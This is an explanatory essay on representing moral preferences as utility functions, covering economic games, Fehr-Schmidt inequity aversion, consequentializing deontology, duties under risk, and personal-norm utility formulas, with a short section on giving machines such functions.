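# Moral preferences as a utility function, and their use in modelling selfless action in machines

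## Selfless choices, economic games and utility functions

Moral preferences are preferences for doing what one thinks is right, apart from its monetary consequences. Economists and psychologists study them mostly through small experiments in which people divide real money. In the simplest, a person receives $10 and may give any part of it to a stranger she will never meet. Nobody will find out what she chose, and there is no second round. She might give $5 and keep the other $5.

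It isn't obvious why people give money away in a one-shot anonymous game, which they play only once and with an unknown partner. They have no reputation to protect and no hope of repayment. Confusion doesn't explain much of the giving either. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review by Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), cites an analysis of more than 3,500 players who had all correctly identified which choice would earn them the most. They still gave away 30.8% of the money on average. Gifts tend to cluster at nothing and at exactly half, as Engel described in a 2011 meta-study. According to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked that meta-study in 2014 and found it robust except for its coding of games in which players can also take money.

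### What a utility function is

An economist can describe the giver's choice with a utility function, which is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. If the giver prefers an even split to keeping everything, the function must give "$5 each" a higher number than "$10 for me". The numbers could be 7 and 4, or 700 and 4, because only their order matters when every option is certain. When the giver has to choose between gambles, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too.

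An agent that maximizes utility can be selfless, although the word "maximizing" can suggest otherwise. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of game theory lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, addresses this misunderstanding. In the slides, a "self-interested" agent has its own view of which states of the world it likes, and it acts on that view. It need not want to harm others or care only about itself. For example, it can like a state in which a stranger has $5.

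The agent need not calculate anything, either, because a utility function describes its choices from outside. Usually several functions fit the same choices. The reference entry *utility function*, on the website GreaterWrong, gives the example of a person choosing among ice creams, whose visible choices are consistent with more than one set of numbers and who may have no such numbers in her head. Several functions also fit the $5 gift. One could assign more utility to equal shares, another could assign more to following the rule "split windfalls evenly", and a third could subtract utility for guilt. All three rank the even split highest, so to distinguish them an experimenter has to find a second choice where their rankings differ.

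Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, define selfishness in terms of a player's monetary payoff. They grant that people may give to feel good or to relieve a bad mood, and that such giving might look selfish under a broader definition. The narrow definition seems right for this purpose, because if any inner satisfaction made an act selfish, no experiment could count against the claim that people are selfish.

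"Utility" has another meaning in moral philosophy, which causes much confusion. For a classical utilitarian such as Jeremy Bentham, utility is pleasure or happiness, and the right act is the one that produces the most of it, counting everyone. An economist's utility function records how one agent ranks her options, whether or not the ranking is a good one, so a miser has a utility function just as a saint does. The two notions share some history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes how growing doubts about the hedonic notion of utility led utilitarian philosophers to look for other foundations for their ethics while economists were developing the concept of preference.

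Heather Roff, a political scientist, thinks the separation is less clean than this. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian. The agent judges each act by how much reward it will bring, just as the utilitarian judges it by pleasure. The two are similar in structure, but her conclusion looks too strong. A utilitarian adds up the welfare of everybody affected, whereas a programmer can attach reward to anything a program can score, including a won chess game or a kept promise. Roff also stresses how designers specify the reward, and that part of her argument holds, because whoever writes the reward function decides what the agent will treat as good.

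### Six games

Giving money to a stranger, telling the truth when it costs money, and turning down an insulting offer are different kinds of conduct, and experimenters have designed a few games to separate them.

- In the dictator game, which is the one described above, a player divides a sum with a recipient who starts with nothing and has no say. Researchers treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism.
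- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn R each (the reward) and two defectors earn P each (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff), where T > R > P > S. Suppose that cooperating costs $1 and hands the other player $3. Then T is $3, R is $2, P is zero and S is a loss of $1. Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other does, and yet two defectors each end up $2 poorer than two cooperators.
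- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money. The responder either accepts it or rejects it, and after a rejection neither player gets anything. A responder who rejects a low offer pays to make the proposer lose more, which economists call altruistic punishment.
- In the trust game, a truster sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to return. The share that comes back measures trustworthiness.
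- In the sender-receiver game, a sender has private information and reports it, truthfully or not, to a receiver. In the simplest version a true report leads to one pair of payments and a false report to another. A "black lie" enriches the sender at the receiver's expense. A "Pareto white lie" makes both of them richer, so that telling the truth costs everybody money.
- In the trade-off game, one person chooses between two ways of paying a group. One gives everyone the same amount, and the other is unequal but has the larger total.

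A player who cared only about her own money would give nothing, defect, accept any positive offer, return nothing to the truster and send whichever report paid better. Real players often behave differently, but some of these departures are weaker evidence of selflessness than others. A proposer who offers half may only fear a rejection, and a truster may expect to make a profit. Capraro and Perc call such behaviour strategically unselfish, because it can earn the player money, depending on what the other player does. They concentrate on purely unselfish choices, which never earn the chooser money. They therefore study the responder in the ultimatum game and the trustee in the trust game, and mostly leave out the first movers.

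### Social preferences and the Fehr-Schmidt formula

During the 1990s economists proposed a series of utility functions that count other people's money as well as one's own, an idea known as social preferences. In John Ledyard's version, one of the simplest possible, a person's utility is her own money plus some fraction of everyone else's. This allows for generosity, but it has trouble explaining an even split by the woman at the screen. If a stranger's dollar is worth less to her than her own, she should give nothing, and if it is worth more, she should give all $10, so an even split is never her single best option.

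Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), started from a different thought, namely that people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them most when they are the ones who come off worse. Write x for a player's own money and y for the other player's. With two players, their formula is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the player is behind, or zero if she isn't behind, and max(x − y, 0) is the amount by which she is ahead, or zero if she isn't ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. α measures how much each dollar of disadvantage bothers her, and β measures how much each dollar of advantage does. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. A player with β equal to 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead. Fehr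 and Schmidt find this very implausible.

In the dictator game with $10, a player who gives g dollars keeps 10 − g, and as long as she gives no more than half she is ahead by 10 − 2g. Her utility is therefore

U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar she gives cuts her lead by $2, because her own pile falls by $1 and the stranger's rises by $1. The dollar is worth giving if 2β is greater than 1. So if her β is above 0.5, she keeps giving until the two are level at $5 each, and if it is below 0.5, she gives nothing. At exactly 0.5, she is indifferent among all gifts from zero to $5. Nobody gives more than half, because past that point she falls behind and each further dollar lowers her utility by 1 + 2α. The table shows this calculation for two players, both with α = 1.

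| Gift | She keeps | Utility if β = 0.6 | Utility if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| $2 | $8 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| $5 | $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $6 | $4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The two values of β come from Fehr and Schmidt, who guessed from offers in the ultimatum game that about 40% of people have β = 0.6, 30% have 0.25 and 30% have zero. For the dictator game, these figures imply that 40% of players give half and 60% give nothing. Fehr and Schmidt compare this prediction with two experiments. In the one by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. In the one by Andreoni and Miller, roughly 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half and 20% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute such an extreme prediction.

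They also suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the lead, which does produce intermediate gifts. If the penalty were the square of the lead divided by 24, for example, the best gift would be $2. But the researcher must then choose a whole curve instead of a single number, and a curve can fit a great many results.

The original formula was appealing because it explained so much with only two parameters. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting leaves her $6 behind the proposer, for a utility of 2 − 6α, while rejecting gives both players nothing and a utility of zero. She therefore rejects the offer if α is greater than one third. Dislike of inequality thus explains both the gift in one game and the refused money in the other. Fehr and Schmidt also showed that it is compatible with selfish-looking behaviour in competitive markets,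 where a player who dislikes unequal outcomes often cannot prevent them.

*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) models a player's utility as a weighted sum of their own money and the other player's, with weights that depend on who is ahead. Results from its 29 games suggested that people care more about raising the total and helping the worst-off than about reducing inequality.

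All of these functions are outcome-based, meaning that they depend only on who receives how much money. Two acts that lead to the same payments must get the same utility, even if one involves a lie or is described in more negative words. This is a strong assumption, and experimenters have since found many situations in which people's choices change even though the payments stay the same.

### Norms, and the proposal of 2021

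People may give because they follow norms, but the word "norm" covers at least three things. Suppose the woman with the $10 believes that giving $5 is right, that other people would disapprove only of a gift below $2, and that most people in her position give nothing. The first belief is her personal norm, which is what she privately believes is right in the situation. The second is the injunctive norm, which is what she believes others approve or disapprove of, and the third is the descriptive norm, which is what she believes others actually do. Because the three beliefs differ this much, the size of her gift is a fair indication of which norm she is following, which it would not be if all three norms were $5.

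The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished personal from social norms, and Robert Cialdini and colleagues later divided social norms into injunctive and descriptive ones. Strictly, descriptive norms concern what other people actually do, but a player in a one-shot anonymous game never sees that, so only her belief about it can affect her choice. Personal norms are the hardest of the three to measure. An experimenter can pay people for correctly guessing what others approve of, because the guess can be checked, but has only a person's word for their personal norms. Personal norms also vary a lot. Capraro and Perc note that they depend on culture and probably on the individual, though their evidence for differences within a single family is only anecdotal.

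They nonetheless build on personal norms. In their account, people who act unselfishly in one-shot anonymous games are mainly trying to do what they personally think is right, beyond the monetary consequences. They apply this explanation to altruism, cooperation, truth-telling, trustworthiness, altruistic punishment and the choice between equality and efficiency. Their proposed utility function adds to the value of the money a term for how right the person thinks the act is, multiplied by how much that person cares about doing right. They add that artificial intelligence should use this formalism "to better navigate the complex landscape of human morality" and to emulate human decisions. They discuss machines in only a few sentences of a review of experiments on people, and they provide no algorithm or test on a machine.

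It is possible to accept part of this and reject the rest. A number may not be able to represent a moral motive at all. Someone who would not lie for any sum is hard to describe with a formula that adds money and rightness together, because with any finite weight on rightness a large enough bribe would outweigh it, unless the value of money levels off. Even a function that fits every choice after the fact might be of little use for prediction, if researchers had to ask people afresh what is right each time the wording of the game changed. Whether anyone should build a machine on such a function is a separate question, and the two aims that Capraro and Perc mention would require different programs. A program that faithfully emulated the dictators in the two experiments above would keep the whole $10 between 20% and 40% of the time. One meant to navigate human morality would need to know what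 people believe is right, including the people who kept the money.

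## Theory: which moral views a utility function can represent

Someone who would not lie for any sum can still have a utility function. Suppose she can either lie or tell the truth, and in each case she may end up with $10 or nothing. She ranks telling the truth with $10 first, telling the truth with nothing second, lying with $10 third and lying with nothing last. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, so telling the truth for nothing has higher utility than lying for $10.

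### From rankings to numbers

The same method works for any finite list of options, as long as the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z. An option's utility can then be the number of options, itself included, that she ranks no higher than it. If she ranks x at least as high as y, transitivity ensures that every option counted for y is also counted for x. If she strictly prefers x, its utility is larger, because x is counted for itself but not for y. This argument doesn't depend on why she ranks the options as she does.

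The result extends to some infinite sets. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes that complete and transitive preferences over any countable set have a utility function. A set is countable if its members fit on a numbered list, even an endless one, as sums of money in whole cents do. Simple counting could now give infinite totals, but they stay finite if the first option on the list adds 1/2 to a total, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on.

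Continuous scales cause some trouble, but a utility function can still represent a duty that no amount of money outweighs, if a person simply keeps or breaks that duty. Suppose a lie that leaves the woman with m dollars has a utility of m/(m + 1), and the truth with m dollars has a utility of 1 + m/(m + 1), where m can be any amount, including fractions of a cent. The fraction rises with m but never reaches 1, so every truthful result scores at least 1 and every lie scores less.

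In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example of a ranking that no utility function can represent. To apply it to duties, we need a duty that comes in continuous degrees, such as that of a witness who can disclose any share of the truth from 0 to 1. She always prefers more disclosure, and money matters to her only when two results involve exactly the same disclosure. Economists call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words by the first letter and then by the second.

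Suppose the witness did have a utility function. At each degree of disclosure, having $1 would have to score higher than having nothing, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different degrees cannot overlap, because everything at a higher degree outranks everything at a lower one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each degree would need a different fraction. But there are uncountably many degrees between 0 and 1 and only countably many fractions, so the function cannot exist.

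Debreu also showed that when options are bundles of quantities, such cases are excluded by adding the condition of continuity, which requires that a small enough change in the options never reverses a strict preference. The witness's preferences violate this condition, since for her the tiniest loss of disclosure outweighs a million dollars. This limit probably matters little in practice. Nobody can tell infinitely many degrees of disclosure apart, and Hibbard argues that AI designers can restrict themselves to finite sets because the universe is finite. A modeller could also store two numbers for each option and compare the second only when the first is tied.

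### How a duty becomes part of an outcome

These rankings treated truth and lying simply as parts of the options. Moral philosophers find that step more contentious, since many moral theories judge acts by something other than their results. They call it consequentializing, or redescribing outcomes to include facts about the act so that a non-consequentialist view can be expressed as maximization. James Dreier set out the method in 1993. In a passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), he proposes taking whatever features of an action a theory treats as relevant and building them into the consequences. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

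The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates the procedure with a man called Abe, who has made a promise. To add numbers, suppose that keeping the promise would produce 10 units of happiness in total and breaking it would produce 12. A utilitarian who counts only happiness would tell Abe to break it. The steps of the procedure are then as follows.

1. Find what the rival theory objects to, which here is the breaking of a promise.
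2. Widen the idea of an outcome to cover everything that would be true if Abe acted, including the fact that he broke his word.
3. Lower the rank of outcomes with that feature, say by 5 units. Breaking the promise now scores 7 and keeping it still scores 10.
4. Tell Abe to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. He keeps his promise.

For an absolute ban, Dreier would give promise-breaking a negative weight that comes before everything else, as disclosure does for the witness.

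In a harder case, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. The revised ranking subtracts 10 units for two broken promises and 5 for one, so it favors breaking his word. This mostly conflicts with common sense. Consequentializers usually reply by making the ranking relative to the person who acts. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so his ranking might subtract 20 for a promise he breaks and 5 for anyone else's. It then subtracts 10 if he keeps his word and 20 if he breaks it, so keeping it ranks higher.

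An economist can accept this last move without much thought, because a utility function already belongs to a particular person. A philosopher who accepts it has to give up an idea that drew many people to consequentialism, because Abe is no longer following the principle that everyone should make the world as good as possible.

### Moral theories that resist

Brown asks which moral theories cannot be represented if "the good" has to be one thing that everybody ought to maximize. In his model, a moral theory specifies which options are right for each agent in each set of alternatives, where each option is a whole possible world. He proves that a theory's verdicts can be derived from a single complete and transitive ranking of worlds if and only if the theory meets three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

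Agent neutrality requires the same options to be right whoever is choosing. A theory that forbids me to violate rights, even to stop you from violating more of them, breaks this condition. Brown rejects the idea of letting the good vary from person to person, because the theory's verdicts would not determine a single ranking. If Abe and Bert are two agents, each chooses only among his own prospects, so no verdict settles how an outcome in Abe's ranking compares with one in Bert's. Many overall rankings therefore fit the same verdicts, and none can be singled out as *the* good.

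That argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't count against utility functions, which were never unique. It also has critics. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown and others that a consequentialist can combine agent-neutral value with constraints of this kind. Dougherty (2013), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology, the family of theories built on duties and prohibitions, are agent-neutral.

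A moral dilemma, in Brown's sense, is a situation in which every option is wrong. A theory with several absolute rights can produce a dilemma if a person has to violate at least one of them. But at least one of any finite set of options has the highest utility, so a maximizer always has something permissible to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an attempt to allow for dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which A is above B, B above C, and C above A, so that every option is outranked by another. A utility function cannot represent this ranking because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle.

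The economist Timur Kuran's account of guilt partly solves this problem. *Modeling exogenous moral norms* (Tippit, 2014) reviews his model, in which total utility is the sum of ordinary satisfaction and a moral term. The moral term is zero if the person meets her own standards, and negative if no available option meets them. In such a dilemma, she still picks the option with the highest total, and the negative term represents her guilt, provided the modeller keeps the two terms separate.

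Dominance is the least intuitive condition. It requires that if x is right and y is wrong in one menu, y is not right in any menu that contains x. Brown's counterexample is a "satisficing" theory, which allows people to do less than the best by counting an option as right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

| World | Well-being | Verdict when w3 is available | Verdict when w4 replaces w3 |
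|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 100 | right | right |
| w2 | 80 | wrong | right |
| w3 | 120 | right | not available |
| w4 | 60 | not available | wrong |

When the menu includes w3, the threshold is 96 and w2 falls below it. When w4 replaces w3, the threshold drops to 80 and w2 just meets it. If the right options are those with the highest utility, w1 must have more utility than w2 on the first menu and the same utility as w2 on the second, so no fixed utilities for w1 and w2 can fit both menus.

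### Choices that depend on the menu

Ordinary politeness produces the same pattern. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a dinner guest who likes apples takes nothing when only one is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude. She would have taken one if there had been two. Similarly, participants in dictator-game experiments give less when they also have the option of taking the recipient's money.

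In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen doubted that one ranking could describe a person's choices while also representing her interests and her idea of what she should do. "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997) opens with a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, but he cares who chooses it.

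A utility function can represent the dinner guest's choices if the modeller treats the last apple as a different option from an apple in a well-filled basket. Suppose an apple from a well-filled basket has a utility of 3, taking nothing has 2, and the last apple has 1. The guest then maximizes utility by taking an apple when the basket is well filled and taking nothing when only one apple is left.

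Franz Dietrich and Christian List built a general framework around this kind of repair in 2017. They represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and how bundles of those properties rank. An option's properties can include its relation to the rest of the menu, such as being the last apple. The framework can then classify theories by the properties they use. In a consequentialist theory, for example, the only properties that matter are those an option has in every context, while in some other theories its relation to the choice situation matters too. Two theories can also agree about every act but differ in their reasons, and utilities alone would not capture that difference.

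### When redescription goes too far

One objection to these repairs is that they make "she maximizes utility" an empty claim. If an option counts as new whenever the menu changes, no two menus share an option. An economist could then assign utility 1 to whatever the person picks from each menu and 0 to everything else, and this function would fit all her choices, even if she made them by throwing dice.

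Brown replies that consequentialism has content because it excludes some theories. He counts this in its favour, especially since he finds moral dilemmas implausible anyway. But his reply depends on the strict version of consequentialism, which uses one ranking for all agents and all sets of options. Letting the ranking vary with both gives up two of his three conditions and leaves a very weak claim.

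A better reply, for anyone modelling behaviour, is to limit in advance how choices can be redescribed. Suppose a researcher allows only two features, money and whether the act is a lie, and assumes that avoiding a lie is worth $5 to a person. She must then predict that the person will lie for $6 but not for $4 in any game where the lie is otherwise of the same kind, and a refusal at $6 would prove her wrong. If she responds by adding "a lie told on a Tuesday" to the list of features, the objection is fair. For the same reason, she has to measure what people think is right separately from the choices she wants to explain.

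Philosophers also object that consequentialized theories are gimmicks. How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. Seth Lazar, who rejects consequentialism, rewrites his own moral theory in consequentialist form so that he can apply decision theory when information is imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone with a practical aim like his can admit the theory is a gimmick and still use it. The objection is more serious for a philosopher who offers the new theory as the truth about morality. W. D. Ross thought that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong. If so, a theory that explains the wrongness by ranking outcomes has the explanation backwards. Defenders answer that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer one outcome to another. Someone building a model only to predict choices does not need to settle this dispute.

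### Prohibitions under risk

Absolute duties are even harder to represent with a utility function when results are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if preferences among gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further conditions, some utility function represents them by its expected value, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. One of the further conditions, also called continuity, requires that for any bad, middling and good result, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. A person who refuses every risk of telling a lie, however small, violates this condition. Suppose the bad result is a lie and the other two are honest. She finds any gamble that might end in the lie worse than the middling result, and a gamble with no such risk is just the good result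 for certain, which she finds better.

Tarsney gives an example of this difficulty in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. A man has tickets to a game this afternoon, but he vaguely remembers promising his friend Petunia that he would help her paint her house. He can't reach her to ask. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to him and the painting 5. Suppose the chance that he promised is 1%.

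If breaking a promise has a utility of minus infinity, the game's expected utility is 0.99 × 20 plus 0.01 times minus infinity, which is minus infinity. He therefore has to paint, and would have to even if the chance of breaking the promise were one in a billion. Worse, a 1% risk and a 90% risk get the same score, so if every option carries some risk of a broken promise, the function doesn't rank the smaller risk above the larger one.

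If the penalty is 1,000 instead of minus infinity, going to the game scores 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which beats 5, so he goes. He would stay and paint if the chance of a promise were above 1.5%. This is much more sensible, but the duty can now be outweighed, and he would knowingly break a promise for a game worth more than 1,005. Tarsney thinks that finite values of this kind give up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

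A middle course is possible if the value of extra money falls fast enough. In the earlier function, m dollars are worth m/(m + 1). If honesty adds 50 instead of 1 and the woman has no money, $9 adds 0.9 to her utility and a 1% risk of lying lowers her expected utility by 0.5, so she accepts the gamble. A 2% risk lowers it by 1, which is more than any sum of money can add. She therefore never knowingly lies for money but still takes small risks of lying. However, she has to be nearly indifferent between $99 and any larger fortune, since the difference is worth less than 0.01 to her. If the gain is something whose value doesn't level off, such as other people's lives, she would knowingly lie for a large enough gain.

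Many deontologists would rather forbid an act only when the chance that it breaks a duty exceeds a threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test such views with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Only shooting him will save them, and nobody is sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose the rule permits shooting when the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. With two such skiers on separate slopes, each 4% likely to be innocent, the rule permits each shot. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both. Finite utilities avoid this contradiction because the expected disutilities of the two shots add up.

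Tarsney gives a different defence of thresholds. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. He gives a kept promise a value of plus infinity and a broken one minus infinity. Painting then dominates the game when the chance that the man promised to paint is 50% or more. At 1% it doesn't, because the game is far more likely to reach a value of 20, so the man may go. This explains where a threshold could come from, which defenders of thresholds had struggled to do. But 50% is a strange threshold when the forbidden act is a killing, since dominance alone would not rule out a 49% chance of shooting an innocent man. Tarsney describes his answer to problems like the two-skier case as imperfect.

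### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness may fail as well. A woman offered a lucrative job far from her ageing father might find that she prefers neither taking it nor staying. If she were indifferent, another $100 in salary would make her prefer the job. If it doesn't, she hasn't ranked the two options, even as equal, and assigning each a single number would misrepresent her preferences.

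Hibbard answers that people make such choices when they have to, and that societies do so whenever they divide money between schools and hospitals. He also argues that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide. But people's choices are weak evidence that they had a ranking, since they might have picked without one. An agent does not need a complete ranking to act, either. Brown notes that if the preferences are transitive, a finite menu always contains at least one option that no other option beats, and the agent can take one of those.

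Picking can leave a person worse off over a series of choices. The woman might swap the job with the extra $100 for staying at home, and later swap staying at home for the job without the $100. She would have lost $100 through two swaps, neither of which she minded. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down, but then she has to remember her past choices. A modeller can represent her with several utility functions, one of which favours income and another her father, and say that she prefers an option only when all of them agree.

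### Utility functions in machines

Hibbard argues for giving machines utility functions. He reasons that an artificial agent knows the world only through the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received, so he defines utility over these whole histories rather than over end results. A designer can lower the utility of any history in which the agent lies, according to how many rules it breaks and how serious they are. This approach applies consequentializing to machines, and it covers duties specific to the agent because the history contains the agent's own acts. It can also cover the politeness of leaving the last apple, as long as the agent observes how many apples there are.

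Hibbard thinks numbers are especially useful where rules conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Hibbard imagines a robot police officer watching a hitman aim at a victim. He assigns 1.0 to the outcome in which nobody is shot, 0.8 if only the hitman dies, 0.2 if only the victim dies and 0 if both die, with other values for wounds. Given his made-up probabilities, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and not shooting has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

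The conflict goes away only because Hibbard has already decided how much a hitman's life counts against a victim's, and he doesn't claim to have found the right numbers. His framework also excludes almost nothing. For any fixed way of behaving, however bad, a designer could give utility 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to the rest. Hibbard doubts that people can describe their values in any set of rules, and he wants machines to learn those values statistically.

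Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to relying on that kind of learning. Utilities fitted to people's choices measure what people prefer, which does not by itself establish what is right. If a population cares less about the lives of a minority, the fitted utilities will reflect that. A designer who leaves ethnicity out of the data has made an ethical choice that did not come from the data. This objection seems right, and it is a further reason to keep the two aims in Capraro and Perc's proposal separate, since fitted utilities could help a machine emulate people without helping it act well.

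In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticize preference-based alignment more broadly. They argue that preferences fail to capture the rich content of human values, that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, and that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than match anyone's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Such standards can often be written as a utility function over histories, but this reply leaves out much of the paper's argument, which is about who sets the standards and how. The incommensurability objection is harder to answer this way, because a single utility function has to rank every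 pair of options, whether or not the people affected do.

A representation theorem guarantees that some utility function fits an agent's choices, but it doesn't reveal the motive behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the method for recasting other moral theories as consequentialist also works in reverse. Anyone can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes happiness. So the fact that a Kantian's choices fit a utility function is no evidence that she secretly cares about consequences.

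Motives still affect what a person does next. The encyclopedia describes a believer who thinks that right acts are those God wills, and that God wills the greatest happiness. He agrees with an ordinary utilitarian about every act, so one utility function fits them both. If he became convinced that God wills torture, he would have to call torture right, while the utilitarian would not. A designer who fitted a function to either man's past choices could not tell from the fit which man the machine would resemble after such a change.

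## Theory: the formulas proposed for moral motives

An economist who wants to predict choices has to say in advance which features of an act count and how to measure them.

The best-known proposals add a moral term to the utility a person gets from money. Suppose person i is considering action a, which would leave her with π_i(a) dollars. The function v_i converts those dollars into utility. Most of the examples below count each dollar as 1 unit of utility, although an extra dollar probably matters less to someone who already has a lot.

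### From moral costs to personal norms

In 2007 Steven Levitt and John List proposed the formula

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + m(a)

where m(a) is the moral benefit of the action, or its moral cost if the number is negative. They thought it depended mainly on how much the action harms other people, on the norms and laws of the society, and on whether anyone is watching. They also assumed that the more a player earns, the less is left for the others. Capraro and colleagues object in their 2022 review that this isn't always so. A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game makes both players poorer, and so does a sender who won't tell a Pareto white lie. They regard the problem as minor, because the formula can take other people's money as a separate input.

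A bigger problem for prediction is that the formula gives no way to measure m. If a woman gives away $5, an observer can infer that giving is morally worth at least $5 more to her than keeping the money, but he infers this from the choice he wanted to explain.

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber improved on this in 2013 by splitting the moral term into a rating and a weight:

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + γ_i N(a)

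N(a) is how appropriate society considers action a, so it is the same for everyone, while γ_i is how much person i cares about behaving appropriately. Krupka and Weber measured N by asking people to rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", with a prize for matching the most common answer. If a researcher converts the answers to numbers between −1 and 1, γ_i is the amount of money person i will give up for one more point of appropriateness. The ratings can come from one group of people and the choices from another, which removes the circularity.

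N is an injunctive norm, and people sometimes disagree with those. The 2022 review gives the example of a vegan choosing between a steak for $5 and a vegan meal for $10. If she thinks other people would rate both meals 0.8, the formula predicts that she buys the steak whatever her γ is, because it is cheaper. A formula that uses her own ratings, say −0.9 for the steak and 0.9 for the vegan meal, predicts that she pays the extra $5 if a point of rightness is worth more than $5/1.8, or about $2.78, to her.

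Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov kept the injunctive norm in 2020 but tried to do without the survey. Their formula is

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + φ_i η(a)

φ_i is again a personal weight, but η(a) comes from the payoffs of the game. They assume that players feel dissatisfied when they get less than they could have got, and that society approves most of the action that leaves the least dissatisfaction in total.

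A small example, which counts every dollar equally, shows how this could work. A dictator can keep $10, split it evenly or give it all away. The rating for each option adds up how much less each person gets than they would from every alternative that pays them more, and the lowest total is best. If the dictator keeps the money, the recipient gets $5 less than from an even split and $10 less than from the full gift, for a total of $15. Giving everything away also totals $15. An even split totals only $10, because each person gets $5 less than their best result, so it gets the best rating even though nobody has been asked what is fair. Now suppose the recipient also has $5 of her own, and the dictator can take it. Her $5 alone changes none of these gaps, but with the option to take it, keeping the $10 and giving $5 both total $20, so keeping no longer has the worse rating. A norm calculated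 from payoffs can therefore explain why people give less when they could also take.

η can't explain all moral behaviour. Suppose a true report pays two players $10 each and a lie pays them $12 each. The truth leaves each of them $2 short and the lie leaves neither short, so η favours the lie. Whenever one option pays everyone less than another, it also brings more dissatisfaction, so no positive φ can make η favour it. Yet Capraro and Perc point out that some people tell the truth in such games. Renaming an action doesn't change η either, because the payoffs stay the same.

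In 2016, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov introduced a way to measure how much people care about norms. Each participant walks a stick figure across a screen past five traffic lights, which turn red as it approaches and green after five seconds. Waiting costs the participant money, and there is no penalty for not waiting. The time a person spends at red lights measures how much weight she puts on following rules. The task has no other player, so she can't be waiting out of kindness to one.

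Capraro and Perc's own formula replaces society's rating with the person's:

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + μ_i P_i(a)

P_i(a) is how right person i thinks action a is, and μ_i, her moral weight, is how much she cares about doing what she thinks is right. The proposed method is to ask people for P directly and then run a regression, a statistical fit that predicts their choices from the ratings and the money. If an extra dollar raises an option's score by 0.2 and an extra point of rightness raises it by 0.8, then a point is worth $4 on average, which is the estimate of μ in dollars.

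The estimate is an average over people, and a single choice reveals little about the person who made it. Someone with a μ of 3 who sees a gap of 1.4 points between two acts behaves just like someone with a μ of 6 who sees a gap of 0.7, because μ times the gap is 4.2 for both. People may also rate an act as acceptable because they are about to do it. Ratings from a separate group avoid this problem, but they measure what people in general think is right, so the formula reflects less of each person's own moral view.

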